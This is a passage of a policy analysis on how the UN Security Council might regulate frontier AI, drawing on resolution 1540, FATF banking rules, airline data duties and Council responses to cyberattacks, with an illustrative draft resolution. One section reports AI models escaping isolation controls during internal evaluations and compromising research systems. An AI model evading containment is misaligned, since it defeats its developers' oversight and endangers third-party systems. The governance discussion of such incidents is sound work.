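However, the Council has acted against legal trade before. It adopted resolution 1540 partly because some of Khan's suppliers had broken no local law. Buying coal from North Korea was ordinary commerce until the Council restricted it. In these cases members considered what the trade made possible, and France reasoned the same way in September when it argued that AI makes dangerous expertise easier to obtain.

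A narrower version of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that frontier AI is too broad a category for the Council to declare a threat to the peace. Centrifuge parts have few uses, so the Council could describe the danger fairly precisely. A general-purpose AI model has far more harmless uses than dangerous ones, so a finding against frontier AI as such would cover an entire industry and give governments very little idea of what to forbid. It would also set a precedent for treating other profitable technologies the same way.

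The Council could avoid much of this by making the finding specific. For instance, it could identify the threat as AI models that give non-state actors real help in making biological weapons, or as agents outside anyone's control that break into other countries' systems. The first finding would stay close to resolution 1540 and to the ban that Dario Amodei proposed. The second would be newer and more contentious, because the intrusions of summer 2026, though serious, did not bring any two countries close to war. A government that wanted to block the finding could reasonably argue that they were crimes or accidents for the police and courts to handle.

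## Do obligations on states change what private firms do?

A Council decision on AI would affect companies only through national law, however precisely it defined the danger. Other industries offer some evidence of how much effect Council orders have on companies once states have turned them into law. That evidence is easy to misread, because states may not enforce the laws they pass, and enforcement may not change what most companies do.

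There is a great deal of information about laws under resolution 1540, much less about enforcement, and very little about companies' conduct. There is more information about the Council's counter-terrorism rules, which reach banks and airlines through states in the same way.

### Laws on paper

By November 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had sent in a report on how they carry out resolution 1540, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). The Committee had written to the other eight that September to encourage them to report. Only 39 states had submitted a voluntary action plan setting out what they intend to do next.

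The Committee's matrices are more informative than a count of reports because they break the resolution down into separate measures. According to a background paper for the 2022 comprehensive review, the Committee had recorded 61% of possible measures worldwide for nuclear weapons, 58% for chemical weapons and only 50% for biological weapons. The BWC ISU (2022), the small office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, highlighted these figures in its statement to the review.

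One likely reason for the gap is that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material and another international body inspects chemical plants, so many governments already needed laws on both. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. If this is right, states did the most to implement resolution 1540 in areas where international inspections already existed.

The number of countries reporting legal frameworks on the production of nuclear materials rose from 32 in 2006 to 71 in 2009 and more than 120 in 2011, according to a UN Security Council (2011) document on the Committee's work. Some of this growth must reflect better reporting, since a state that had regulated its uranium plants for decades would be counted only after it told the Committee.

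*Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* (2019), a doctoral dissertation, followed all UN members from 2006 to 2015 and found that they had implemented fewer than half of the obligations as the Committee sets them out. States with sensitive materials or busy transit ports had done better on the obligations most relevant to them, and the dissertation concludes from this that the world is safer than it was in 2004. This conclusion goes further than the data, which cover the measures states had in place, not the shipments they stopped.

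A filled field in a matrix shows that the Committee's experts found a measure, usually a law or regulation. The matrix also has fields for enforcement, but a state can fill one by pointing to a penalty in its criminal code, such as ten years in prison for exporting centrifuge parts without a licence. The field looks the same whether prosecutors have brought twenty cases or none, and whether or not customs officers at the main port could recognise a centrifuge part. The Committee cautions that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance.

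The officials who supply the information may not know the answer either. The Stimson Center describes a survey that reached 105 of the 123 national contact points that existed in 2020. Only 34 replied, and the survey found that many had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their roles.

Some governments recognise the problem. According to the United Nations summary of an August 2025 meeting, South Korea asked the Committee to consider whether the matrix template, last revised in 2017, was still adequate. At a forum for officials and companies in Manila in March 2026, UNODA heard officials say repeatedly that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to judge a country's controls. They also wanted to know how early a system detects risks and how thoroughly companies and other institutions have built compliance into their procedures, neither of which the matrix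 records.

### Why states pass export-control laws

Resolution 1540 bound every state on the same day, so there is no unaffected group of countries for comparison. Researchers have instead looked at what the states that did more to implement it had in common.

Stinnett, Early and colleagues took this approach in *Complying by Denying* (2011) and emphasised capacity, meaning whether a government has the money and trained officials to run a licensing system. The 2019 dissertation also found that states had implemented more of the resolution if they were richer, received more foreign aid, had stronger security interests or belonged to a group of exporting countries with common controls. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement had also implemented more of it, which is surprising because India, Iran and other members had criticised the resolution.

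These findings support two explanations for why states fall short. The rules may be unclear or officials may lack training and time, in which case states need help. Governments may instead be weighing the advantages and drawbacks of complying, in which case they need pressure or rewards. The dissertation found evidence for both, and recommends publicly praising states that do well and criticising those that do not. The Committee has so far relied almost entirely on help.

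Conroy (2016), in *Keeping Up with the Neighbors*, tested whether countries that respect the rule of law at home also carry out their non-proliferation duties. He measured the rule of law by the share of a country's money held in forms that depend on contracts, (M2 − M1) / M2, where M1 is cash and money available on demand, and M2 adds savings deposits and similar holdings. The ratio is higher where people trust the courts to enforce contracts, because they leave more of their money in the bank.

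Conroy compared this ratio with two scores from a nuclear security index covering 176 countries. Countries with a stronger rule of law had better overall scores, but not better scores on the part of the index that dealt with resolution 1540. Both scores were correlated with the record of a country's neighbours. Governments may copy each other, or neighbours may share a donor, a large trading partner or a regional organisation that pressed them all at once. A correlation cannot separate these explanations. Reporting also counted towards the 1540 score, so a state could raise it by filing reports.

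Southeast Asia's record is a reason not to expect too much from neighbours. Twenty-two years after the resolution, six of ASEAN's eleven members have passed export-control laws, according to UNODA.

Malaysia is one of the six. The resolution required Malaysia to control exports, but the country seems to have acted mainly for other reasons. It had little to gain in security from export controls, feared losing trade, and passed its law six years after the Khan affair. Interviews with Malaysian officials suggest that the decisive factors were a change in the country's leadership and the political and economic rewards offered, especially by the United States.

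### From the statute to the exporter

A survey of 289 small and medium-sized companies about trade controls found that those under more regulatory pressure had broader compliance programmes, but only where the people in charge knew the rules well. The survey did not examine what the companies shipped, and it cannot prove that regulatory pressure caused the broader programmes. It does suggest that a strict law can change little among smaller exporters if nobody tells them about it.

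Germany's industry conferences on resolution 1540, the Wiesbaden Process, try to address this problem. They bring companies together with the officials who license their exports. In 2023 Germany added a conference for universities and regulators, where participants worked on easy-to-use guidance about transfers of know-how. PNNL, a US government laboratory, sent its industry self-regulation team to the November 2015 Wiesbaden meeting. The team was also following compliance programmes in Japanese industry.

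Nobody seems to have shown that the Wiesbaden Process changes what companies sell. Accounts of it mostly describe who attended and what they discussed. A better test would compare the suspicious orders that companies refused or reported before and after taking part, or compare participants with similar companies that did not take part. Either comparison would be imperfect, because companies that attend a non-proliferation conference probably already take the issue seriously.

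Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, argues that compliance with export rules is likely to depend on convincing people that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons technology matters. He also wants companies and governments to share information about suspect inquiries. A conference can help with both, but a sales manager whose bonus depends on an order has a reason not to examine it closely.

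Where exporters have become more careful, the United States is part of the reason, along with the Council. It promotes resolution 1540 but has also increasingly enforced its own non-proliferation rules outside its territory, as *Going it Alone*, an article in *Contemporary Security Policy*, describes. Peterson (2021) argues in *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* that US sanctions can also lead third parties to change their behaviour before the United States acts against them. An exporter that fears losing access to American banks and customers may turn down an order without considering the Council's resolutions.

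China's record shows that export control laws can improve without stopping the flow of goods to weapons programmes. Lieggi (2010), in *From Proliferator to Model Citizen?*, thought China's progress on export controls could be a model for other Asian countries, though it was still moving only slowly towards international standards. Yet government officials have estimated that about 90% of the goods bound for the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea travel through China. Geography and the size of Chinese trade explain some of this, but a matrix of China's laws would not show this traffic.

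### Banks and the Financial Action Task Force

Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is about as broad as resolution 1540. It obliges every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' money and stop people on its territory from providing them with funds. It has affected private business much more than resolution 1540 has, largely because of an organisation outside the UN.

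The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and the FATF took on terrorist financing in October 2001. It cannot legally bind anyone, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, and in 2005 the UN Security Council strongly urged every state to apply them. UN counter-terrorism staff attend meetings of the FATF and its regional counterparts, according to the Council's *Briefings by Chairs of subsidiary bodies of the Security Council* (2022).

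The standards' 40 recommendations are far more specific than the phrase "appropriate effective" in resolution 1540. They call for governments to make banks identify their customers and the people who really own client companies, keep records for at least five years and report suspicious transactions. They also call for supervisors to have the power to inspect and punish banks.

Officials from other countries then evaluate each member. They read its laws, visit the country and interview supervisors, prosecutors and bankers. Their published report marks the laws and the results separately. Results include whether supervisors find failings at banks and get them corrected. A government with good laws can therefore get poor marks for failing to use them. The 1540 Committee does not mark results, and a state gets a peer review under resolution 1540 only if it asks for one.

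If a country has serious failings, the FATF can put it on a public list, usually called the grey list, and agree a plan of action with its government. Banks elsewhere then tend to check transactions with that country more closely, which makes trade and borrowing slower and more expensive. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The true effect may be smaller, because countries on the list often have other problems that deter investors.

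The list does seem to change what governments do. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing. Pakistan joined the grey list in 2018 and had to complete 34 actions, including prosecuting leaders of groups on the UN's sanctions lists, before it came off in 2022. The Council had required all states to bring such people to justice since 2001, but Pakistan acted when its access to finance was at stake.

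Even with inspections and a costly penalty, the FATF has had more success in getting countries to pass good laws than in making those laws effective. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% ten years earlier. But only a small minority supervised the private sector effectively, and 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed were rated low or moderate for the precautions that banks and other businesses took. In a 2025 update, it reported that 69% of countries had major or structural weaknesses in investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing. The FATF's latest round of evaluations, which began in 2024, puts more weight on results.

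### When banks do too much

Despite the low marks, banks responded to the rules by hiring large compliance departments, buying software to screen payments and closing the accounts of customers who had done nothing wrong.

In 2013, for example, the British bank Barclays decided to close the accounts of many small money-transfer companies. One of them was Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to send money to relatives in Somalia, where there were almost no formal banks. Dahabshiil won a court order that delayed the closure, and the two companies later settled.

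Banks do this because the expected cost of a fine can exceed what they earn from a customer. Suppose a bank earns $20,000 a year from a charity that works in a war zone, and thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that a payment will go astray and lead to a $500 million fine. The expected cost of the fine is $50,000 a year, so the bank does better by dropping the charity, although the charity is almost certainly honest. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities an even larger sum, $1.9 billion, over failures in its controls on money laundering and sanctions.

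The FATF said in 2014 that its standards did not require banks to cut off whole classes of customers, and in 2025 it revised them to stress that precautions should be proportionate to the risk. Neither step does much to change banks' incentives, because national regulators impose the fines. Heavy penalties for breaching a vague duty encourage companies to avoid anything that might be risky, even if it is lawful.

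### Airlines and passenger data

Airlines have a much clearer duty. In resolution 2396 of December 2017, the Council decided that states must require airlines to send them advance passenger information, mainly passport and flight details. States must also develop the ability to collect and analyse booking records, which can include payment details and contact numbers. The aim is to identify terrorists, particularly fighters returning from Syria and Iraq, before they arrive.

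The airline must send a fixed set of data in a standard format by a certain time. If it doesn't, the authorities at the destination notice almost immediately, because the plane lands and they have no passenger list. They can fine the airline or, in a serious case, refuse it permission to fly there. An Irish airline flying to a country outside the EU therefore has to satisfy that country's government as well as its own.

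Airlines had started giving governments passenger data long before the Security Council adopted Resolution 2396 in 2017. A 2004 EU law provided for fines of several thousand euros per journey if the data was missing or false, and the United States had made similar demands since the attacks of 2001. The resolution obliged every state to require the data from airlines. Its effect was therefore greatest in countries that had not yet done so, many of which lacked a system to receive the data. A UN programme has helped them build one since 2019.

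The duty has legal limits too. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that governments could not routinely keep every passenger's booking records for five years, because most passengers give no reason for suspicion.

The Council has been slower to turn its concern about newer technologies into duties of this kind. According to Global Issues, members planned only a presidential statement for the Council's September 2026 meeting on terrorism, which was to cover militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms. Whatever the statement's wording on technology, a software company would need something closer to the airlines' data format to know what to do differently.

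### What made companies respond

A defined duty was necessary in all three industries, but the export controls suggest that it is not sufficient. An exporter with a national control list knows which machine tools need a licence. Deciding whether the buyer is honest is harder, and nobody might check that decision unless the machine is found in the wrong place. Airlines comply more reliably, partly because their failures are easy to see.

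Inspection is harder when the failure is hidden inside a company. A bank supervisor has to sample files, question staff and test the software, and the FATF's figures suggest that few countries do this well. The banks' experience also shows that strong penalties can partly make up for missing inspection, but with harm to lawful customers. A grey-listing is less targeted than a fine on the company that broke the rules, because it raises costs for every bank in the country, including the careful ones.

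In each case the Council created a legal duty, but the penalty companies feared most came from governments that controlled something the companies could not easily do without, such as dollar payments or landing rights. AI developers want access to foreign markets, so the government of a large market could make similar demands of them as a condition of selling there.

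## What the Council has done about cyber threats to privately owned systems

Cyberattacks resemble threats from AI more than any other threat the Council has discussed at length. Companies own most of the networks attackers enter, write the software attackers exploit and hold much of the evidence afterwards. Security Council Report notes that this mix of public and private roles makes it harder to regulate and put agreed rules into practice.

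The Council has discussed the subject since 2016. By March 2026 it had still not adopted a resolution or presidential statement devoted to cybersecurity.

### Ten years of meetings

Spain and Senegal convened the first meeting on cyber threats in November 2016. In 2020 Estonia led an Arria-formula meeting on preventing conflict in cyberspace, and Indonesia led another on attacks against critical infrastructure, meaning services such as electricity and health care that people depend on. Security Council Report's *What's In Blue* lists a closed meeting in December 2021 on harm to civilians. All of these meetings were informal, so they could not create obligations.

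After holding the Council's first formal debate on cybersecurity in June 2021, Estonia sought agreement on a presidential statement noting, among other things, that existing international law applies to what states do with digital technology. All five permanent members had already accepted this in other UN talks, but Council members disagreed over the wording. Some also feared that a Council text would interfere with the General Assembly's work, and Estonia dropped the draft.

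South Korea held a second debate in June 2024, with almost 70 speakers, according to the United Nations. Like the first, it produced no obligation. Supporters of a larger role for the Council wanted regular briefings and reports from the Secretary-General. Egypt warned against using the Council as "a legislative body that attempts to set norms and rules", much as Pakistan had objected to resolution 1540 twenty years earlier.

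Members have been just as cautious about particular attacks. In February 2020 Georgia wrote to the Council about a large cyberattack on its government, courts, media and private companies. Members discussed it in private, and Estonia, Britain and the United States then told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia denied this, and the Council took no further action.

The Council's inaction is partly due to governments rarely asking it to act. In 2022, Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over a cyberattack and informed the Council by letter. Security Council Report found that few such letters invoke Article 39, and that the states sending them have generally not asked for a meeting. They may expect a veto or not want to reveal how they know who attacked them.

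The Council also discusses cyber threats in debates on other subjects. At an open debate in October 2026, members considered cyber threats along with other dangers to shipping, according to Global Issues.

### Where the Council came closest to a duty

The Council has created one obligation that reaches technology companies, though it did so to fight terrorism. In 2015 it confirmed that its asset freeze on al-Qaida and Islamic State covers resources used for "Internet hosting and related services" in support of anyone on the list. States must therefore stop web-hosting companies on their territory from selling server space to a listed group. As usual, the obligation reaches companies through states. Because it applies only to listed names, it does not require companies to protect their servers against unidentified hackers.

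In May 2022 the United States proposed a draft resolution on North Korea that came closer to a cyber rule. The draft would have put the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers, on the sanctions list. It also called on states to take "appropriate measures" to stop North Koreans from using their territory for cyber operations that evaded sanctions or helped the country's weapons programmes. These could include sending the hackers home and closing businesses associated with them.

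The case for treating these attacks as a threat to the peace was unusually strong. UN experts had been reporting for years that North Korea used them to raise money and evade sanctions. In March 2024, almost two years after the draft, their final report covered 58 suspected attacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. The proceeds helped pay for nuclear weapons and missiles. Banks and cryptocurrency companies were among the main victims.

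Thirteen members voted for the draft, and China and Russia vetoed it. The cyber provisions do not seem to have been the main reason for the vetoes, since Security Council Report describes strong support for them during the negotiations. They were part of a wider sanctions package and failed with it. They were also fairly weak, because the draft only "called on" states to act and the sponsors had made clear that the listed measures were examples.

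### A hospital company before the Council

The Council heard its most detailed evidence from a victim on 8 November 2024, at a formal briefing on ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The United States requested the briefing with support from five other members, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing on Threats Posed by Ransomware Attacks against Hospitals* (2024).

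At the UN Security Council's *9779th meeting* (2024), Eduardo Conrado, the president of Ascension, a non-profit company with 120 American hospitals, described a cyberattack on the company that May. Nurses searched paper files for patients' medications, and runners carried printed scans to surgeons. He said Ascension took 37 days to restore its records, spent about $130 million on its response and lost $900 million in operating revenue. The company worked with the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency, which could investigate in a way the Council could not.

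Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, asked Council members to consider using their mandate for cybersecurity as they had for physical security. They disagreed about whether the mandate applied. Russia did not see an immediate and specific threat to international peace. China called ransomware essentially a crime and wanted specialists to discuss it elsewhere. Japan accepted that the Council might find it hard to treat a single incident as a threat to the peace, but suggested that a trend of such attacks could qualify.

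The United States said that the gangs behind the most damaging ransomware had ties to Russia, and that President Biden had asked President Putin to rein them in. Russia replied that its accusers had sent no requests through the UN's directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, and that the source of an attack is virtually impossible to identify reliably. Both accounts of the requests could be true, because Biden had made his in person. But his request did not oblige Russia to do anything an independent body could check.

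Slovenia suggested putting cybercriminals on sanctions lists, but the briefing produced no decision to do so and no other obligation. More than 50 states joined a press statement alongside the meeting (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, *Joint Press Stakeout on Ransomware Attacks Against Healthcare Facilities*, 2024), but it was not an act of the Council.

### The voluntary norms of 2015

States have gone further outside the Council. In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including all five permanent members, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The General Assembly has endorsed them repeatedly. The norms apply only to states, but several are of little use unless private companies cooperate.

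One norm is that states should not knowingly allow anyone to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means. This resembles the older duty of due diligence. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships hit mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. A rented server is much harder to notice than a minefield. A government often learns about it only from the company that owns it or from a victim abroad, and then needs a law that lets it order the company to disconnect the server.

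A later group of government experts said in 2021 that states need not monitor everything on their networks, but should take reasonable steps once they know of a problem. It is still unclear whether international law requires even this. Japan told the Council in 2024 that states had not agreed on how due diligence applies to cyber operations.

Under the norms on critical infrastructure, states should protect their own infrastructure and not damage anyone else's. Each government decides what counts as critical. It can set security standards for a hospital or a power company, but the operator has to buy the equipment, train the staff and install the updates.

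States should also take reasonable steps to protect supply chains, so that customers can trust the digital products they buy. This depends heavily on companies, as the SolarWinds attack of 2020 showed. Hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a Texas software company, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. FireEye, a private security firm, discovered the code while investigating a breach of its own network. The American government formally blamed Russian intelligence four months later.

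Finally, states should encourage people to report security flaws responsibly and should share what they know about remedies. Usually only the company that wrote the software can repair it properly. Governments also have a reason to keep some flaws secret, because their own spies may want to use them. The European Union has gone beyond this norm without needing the Council to act. Its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 places a precise duty on companies, requiring manufacturers from September 2026 to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

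In July 2025 a working group open to all UN members agreed by consensus to set up a Global Mechanism to continue these talks. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, calls it the first permanent UN mechanism on the subject. The Mechanism held its first plenary in New York in July 2026, according to Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026).

The mechanism is unlikely to produce binding rules soon. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records that delegations at the opening session preferred carrying out the existing norms to negotiating new agreements. Russia and China have long wanted a binding treaty, whereas many Western governments think existing law and the norms are enough. Delegations also wanted to keep the mechanism intergovernmental while hearing from companies and researchers. Companies that own the networks can therefore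 advise the mechanism, but they have no vote in it and no obligations under it.

### Viasat, 2022

About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network belonging to the American company Viasat. They got in through a badly configured remote-access system, reached the part of the network used to manage customers' modems, and sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. Thousands of customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connection. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines.

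Private companies held most of the technical evidence. Viasat had the network records and hired Mandiant, a security firm, to help investigate. Researchers at another firm, SentinelOne, found what appeared to be the destructive program on a public website for checking suspicious files. Together, the records and the program could show how the attack worked, but they were much weaker evidence of who had ordered it.

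On 10 May, about eleven weeks after the attack, the European Union, Britain, the United States and several other governments blamed Russia for it. Britain cited British and American intelligence. The governments did not publish that intelligence, so other countries had to decide whether to trust them.

It is hard to identify any consequence Russia faced for this attack in particular, because Western governments were already imposing broad sanctions over the invasion. Viasat bore much of the immediate cost and shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The Council took no decision on the attack, and Russia could have vetoed one.

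The norms did not help much either. If the attribution is correct, a government that had helped write the rule on critical infrastructure damaged a network serving civilians in several countries. Russia could argue that the network was a military target because Ukraine's armed forces used it, but this would not explain the harm to customers in countries that were not at war.

The attack also exposed a badly configured remote-access system, which no Russian promise would fix. In December 2022 the EU adopted a law that extended mandatory cybersecurity rules to operators of ground-based space infrastructure. It had been working on the law since 2020, so the attack was not the original reason for it. Such rules change what operators have to do even when nobody can punish the attacker.

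### Spyware vendors

Commercial spyware secretly takes over a phone and reads its messages. Its makers sell it mainly to governments, ostensibly for use against criminals and terrorists. The best-known maker is NSO Group, the Israeli company behind Pegasus.

Other companies uncovered much of what NSO's customers were doing. In 2019 WhatsApp found that someone had used a flaw in its software to send spyware to about 1,400 devices. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, helped identify the journalists and activists among the targets. WhatsApp then sued NSO in California.

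National governments acted well before the Council discussed the subject. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, on its Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell them technology. Within weeks, the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on its debts. Also in November, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the list of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. Israel had already been licensing NSO's exports, so it could have restricted them earlier.

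Council members first met on spyware in January 2025, more than three years after the American restrictions. The United States convened the informal meeting with 15 co-sponsors, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on Commercial Spyware and the Maintenance of International Peace* (2025). An American diplomat called for greater efforts to get justice for victims and other countries pledged action, according to The Record's *UN Security Council members meet on spyware for first time* (2025), but the meeting created no obligation.

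Google again had information that most governments lacked. Shane Huntley, who led its threat-analysis group, told members that his team was tracking about 40 spyware vendors. According to CyberMaterial, he also said that such companies were behind 20 of the 25 "zero-day" exploits discovered in 2023. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. Huntley's figures showed that restricting NSO alone would leave most of the industry unaffected.

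The lawsuit affected NSO more than the meeting did. In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge later reduced the punitive damages to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users.

An obligation on states to control spyware vendors would face a particular difficulty, because a government may be a customer of the vendor it is supposed to police. National measures also depend on political will. In December 2025 the US Treasury lifted sanctions on three people it had previously linked to Intellexa, another vendor, but left its other measures against the company in place.

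### Talk, norms or national action?

Ten years of Council meetings have not produced even a non-binding statement on cybersecurity. However, the 2022 draft on North Korea shows that the Council can write cyber duties when they fit an existing sanctions regime and someone has gathered the evidence. The meetings also had some practical value. Japan's suggestion about trends, for example, gives members a way to identify a threat to the peace without waiting for one catastrophic attack.

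National action can address some of these threats without the Council, but there is less evidence that voluntary norms can. American officials restricted NSO under their own export rules, and WhatsApp relied on American law. The norms gave governments shared terms for complaints about Russia, but there is little sign that they stopped an attack.

National action has had measurable effects on ransomware. In February 2024 police from Britain, the United States and other countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, then one of the most active gangs. That May, the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian they identified as its leader. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that victims paid about 35% less in ransoms in 2024 than in 2023. It attributed the fall partly to police operations and partly to more victims refusing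 to pay. But LockBit was back online within days in a weaker form, and the police could not arrest Khoroshev in Russia.

As with banks and airlines, these measures worked best when governments controlled something the target needed, either American technology or a server in a cooperative country. Countries without such control have to rely on others. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware crippled its finance ministry and other public bodies, and the United States later gave it $25 million to strengthen its defences. If the Council ordered every state to investigate such gangs and shut down their servers, Costa Rica would have a legal claim against the government that sheltered its attackers, but Russia could veto the order.

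## Can a rule written for weapons be rewritten for AI models?

Training a large AI model is lawful, so a Council order about it would have to specify which models and conduct it covered, in words that 193 governments could turn into law. Governments would know roughly what an order to shut down ransomware gangs meant, because extortion and breaking into computers are already crimes almost everywhere. The obvious text to adapt for AI is resolution 1540, and parts of it may already apply.

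### What resolution 1540 already covers

In 2004 the UN Security Council required states to forbid non-state actors to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to "assist or finance" such work. Suppose someone with no scientific training asks a chatbot how to grow and spread a dangerous pathogen, and the chatbot gives useful answers. Software cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to look at the company. In most countries, criminal law punishes a helper who knew what the help was for. A developer that knowingly sold its model to a terrorist group would therefore be guilty, and being a lawful business would be no defence, because no state had authorised that sale. But if the developer simply failed to notice the chatbot conversation, it would probably not be convicted.

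The resolution's controls on "related materials" could go further, since they apply regardless of what anyone knew. They cover technology on national control lists, and the definition does not exclude software. A government could put the weights of a capable biology model on its list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The government would then have to make the developer guard the weights and apply for a licence to export them. But each state chooses what to list, as the World Trade Organization points out, and a state that lists no AI has no such duty.

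In January 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to the weights of the most advanced AI models, except open-weight ones. In May, before most companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

Two legal studies conclude that the resolution needs widening. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, thinks that an autonomous AI system can count as a "means of delivery" if it was designed to deliver the weapons the resolution covers. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that AI improves a delivery system but is not one itself. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because the definition already covers a drone built to spray a pathogen, whatever steers it, and neither reading extends it to a chatbot.

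Both studies are less convincing on related materials. Nicolini argues the category has always meant things such as precursors, toxins and specialised equipment. Punzi thinks the resolution seems to exclude dual-use technology, because its provisions concern items whose specific purpose is to spread weapons. But the words "specially designed" appear only in the definition of delivery systems. For related materials, it is enough that an item "could be used" for weapons, and national lists include precision machine tools, which are clearly dual-use.

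Nicolini's better argument is that governments have never treated AI systems as covered by resolution 1540. She concentrates on weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that may have chosen its own targets in Libya in 2020, and deliberately leaves out AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction. She is right that the resolution does not cover a drone carrying ordinary explosives. AI that helps someone build a biological weapon is easier to bring under the resolution. Governments can already use it to act against such help, but they can also choose to ignore AI.

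### A draft with five duties

Nicolini suggests two remedies. The Council could amend resolution 1540, which would build on duties states already understand, but she expects technologically advanced states to resist. Or it could adopt a new resolution, which would fit the technology better but might take years to negotiate.

The draft below follows her idea of a new resolution but is only an illustration, and no government has tabled it. The Council would find that two things threaten the peace: AI models that give non-state actors real help with weapons of mass destruction, and AI agents that break into other countries' systems. Acting under Chapter VII, it would then decide that every state must, by national law:

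- forbid anyone to use an AI system, or knowingly supply one, to help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and make developers take reasonable steps to block such help;
- make developers obtain a licence, or at least register, before they train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations;
- make them protect the weights of such a model against theft and get permission before sending them abroad;
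- make them test such a model for dangerous abilities before release and give the government the results;
- make every developer report a serious incident within 15 days of discovering it, and pass the report on to any other state affected.

The ban on weapons assistance and the rules on guarding and exporting model weights follow resolution 1540 fairly closely. The rest has less existing regulation to build on. In 2004 the resolution's sponsors could point to export-licensing systems that had existed for decades, whereas many governments are still deciding what to ask of AI developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of Parliament, lists ten gaps to fill, including evidence of safety before release, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a developer.

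The threshold of 10²⁶ comes from California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as does the 15-day limit. It counts the arithmetic operations that computers perform during training. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters a model uses at a time by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it learns from, and then by six. The Chinese company Moonshot reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2, a model it released in July 2025:

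6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

The draft's licensing, security and testing duties would not have applied to Kimi K2, which was among the strongest open-weight models of its day. The model's training compute was also below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gave 10²⁴ as an example of where licensing might start, which would have included Kimi K2.

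*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that seventeen jurisdictions defined the models they regulate. Only the EU and South Korea used a number to do this. The other fifteen relied on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces.

With a numerical threshold, a developer knows before training whether it needs a licence. But any threshold goes out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about an eighth of that in three years and fall below the threshold. Trager and colleagues accept that someone would have to keep adjusting the threshold.

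### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose an American developer trains a model above the threshold and uses it only to write code and run experiments for its own staff. The United States would have to license the training and make the developer protect the weights. The testing duty would not apply, because the developer never releases the model.

This gap is serious because a model can cause harm outside the company without any customer using it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face.

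The Council could require tests before a model is first used, whether inside or outside the company. But OpenAI was testing its models when they escaped. A rule that only required more testing would create more opportunities for the same accident, so states would also have to regulate how developers isolate a model during a test. The British committee seems right to group internal deployment, training and "enforceable containment" under one heading in its list of gaps.

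Unreleased models are also hard for outsiders to detect. A shipment of centrifuge parts may pass through several countries, and customs officers in any of them can inspect it. A model on its developer's own servers crosses no border, so the host state is the only government that can intervene, and it may not know that the model exists. Trager and colleagues would also license large data centres, such as those with more than 1,000 advanced chips, and require their operators to report customers who train frontier models. Their reports would give the government a second source of information, unless the developer owns the data centre.

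### An open-weight model downloaded abroad

Moonshot published the weights of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026. Suppose that a model published in this way turned out to give real help with a pathogen, and that a group in another country downloaded it for that purpose. (Nothing suggests that K3.1 Pro would give such help.)

If the model was above the threshold, China would have had to license and test it before publication. After publication, only the country where the group operates could do much. It could prosecute people for working on the weapon, but it would first have to find them. The United States could order an American website to take the model down, but copies would remain on other people's computers.

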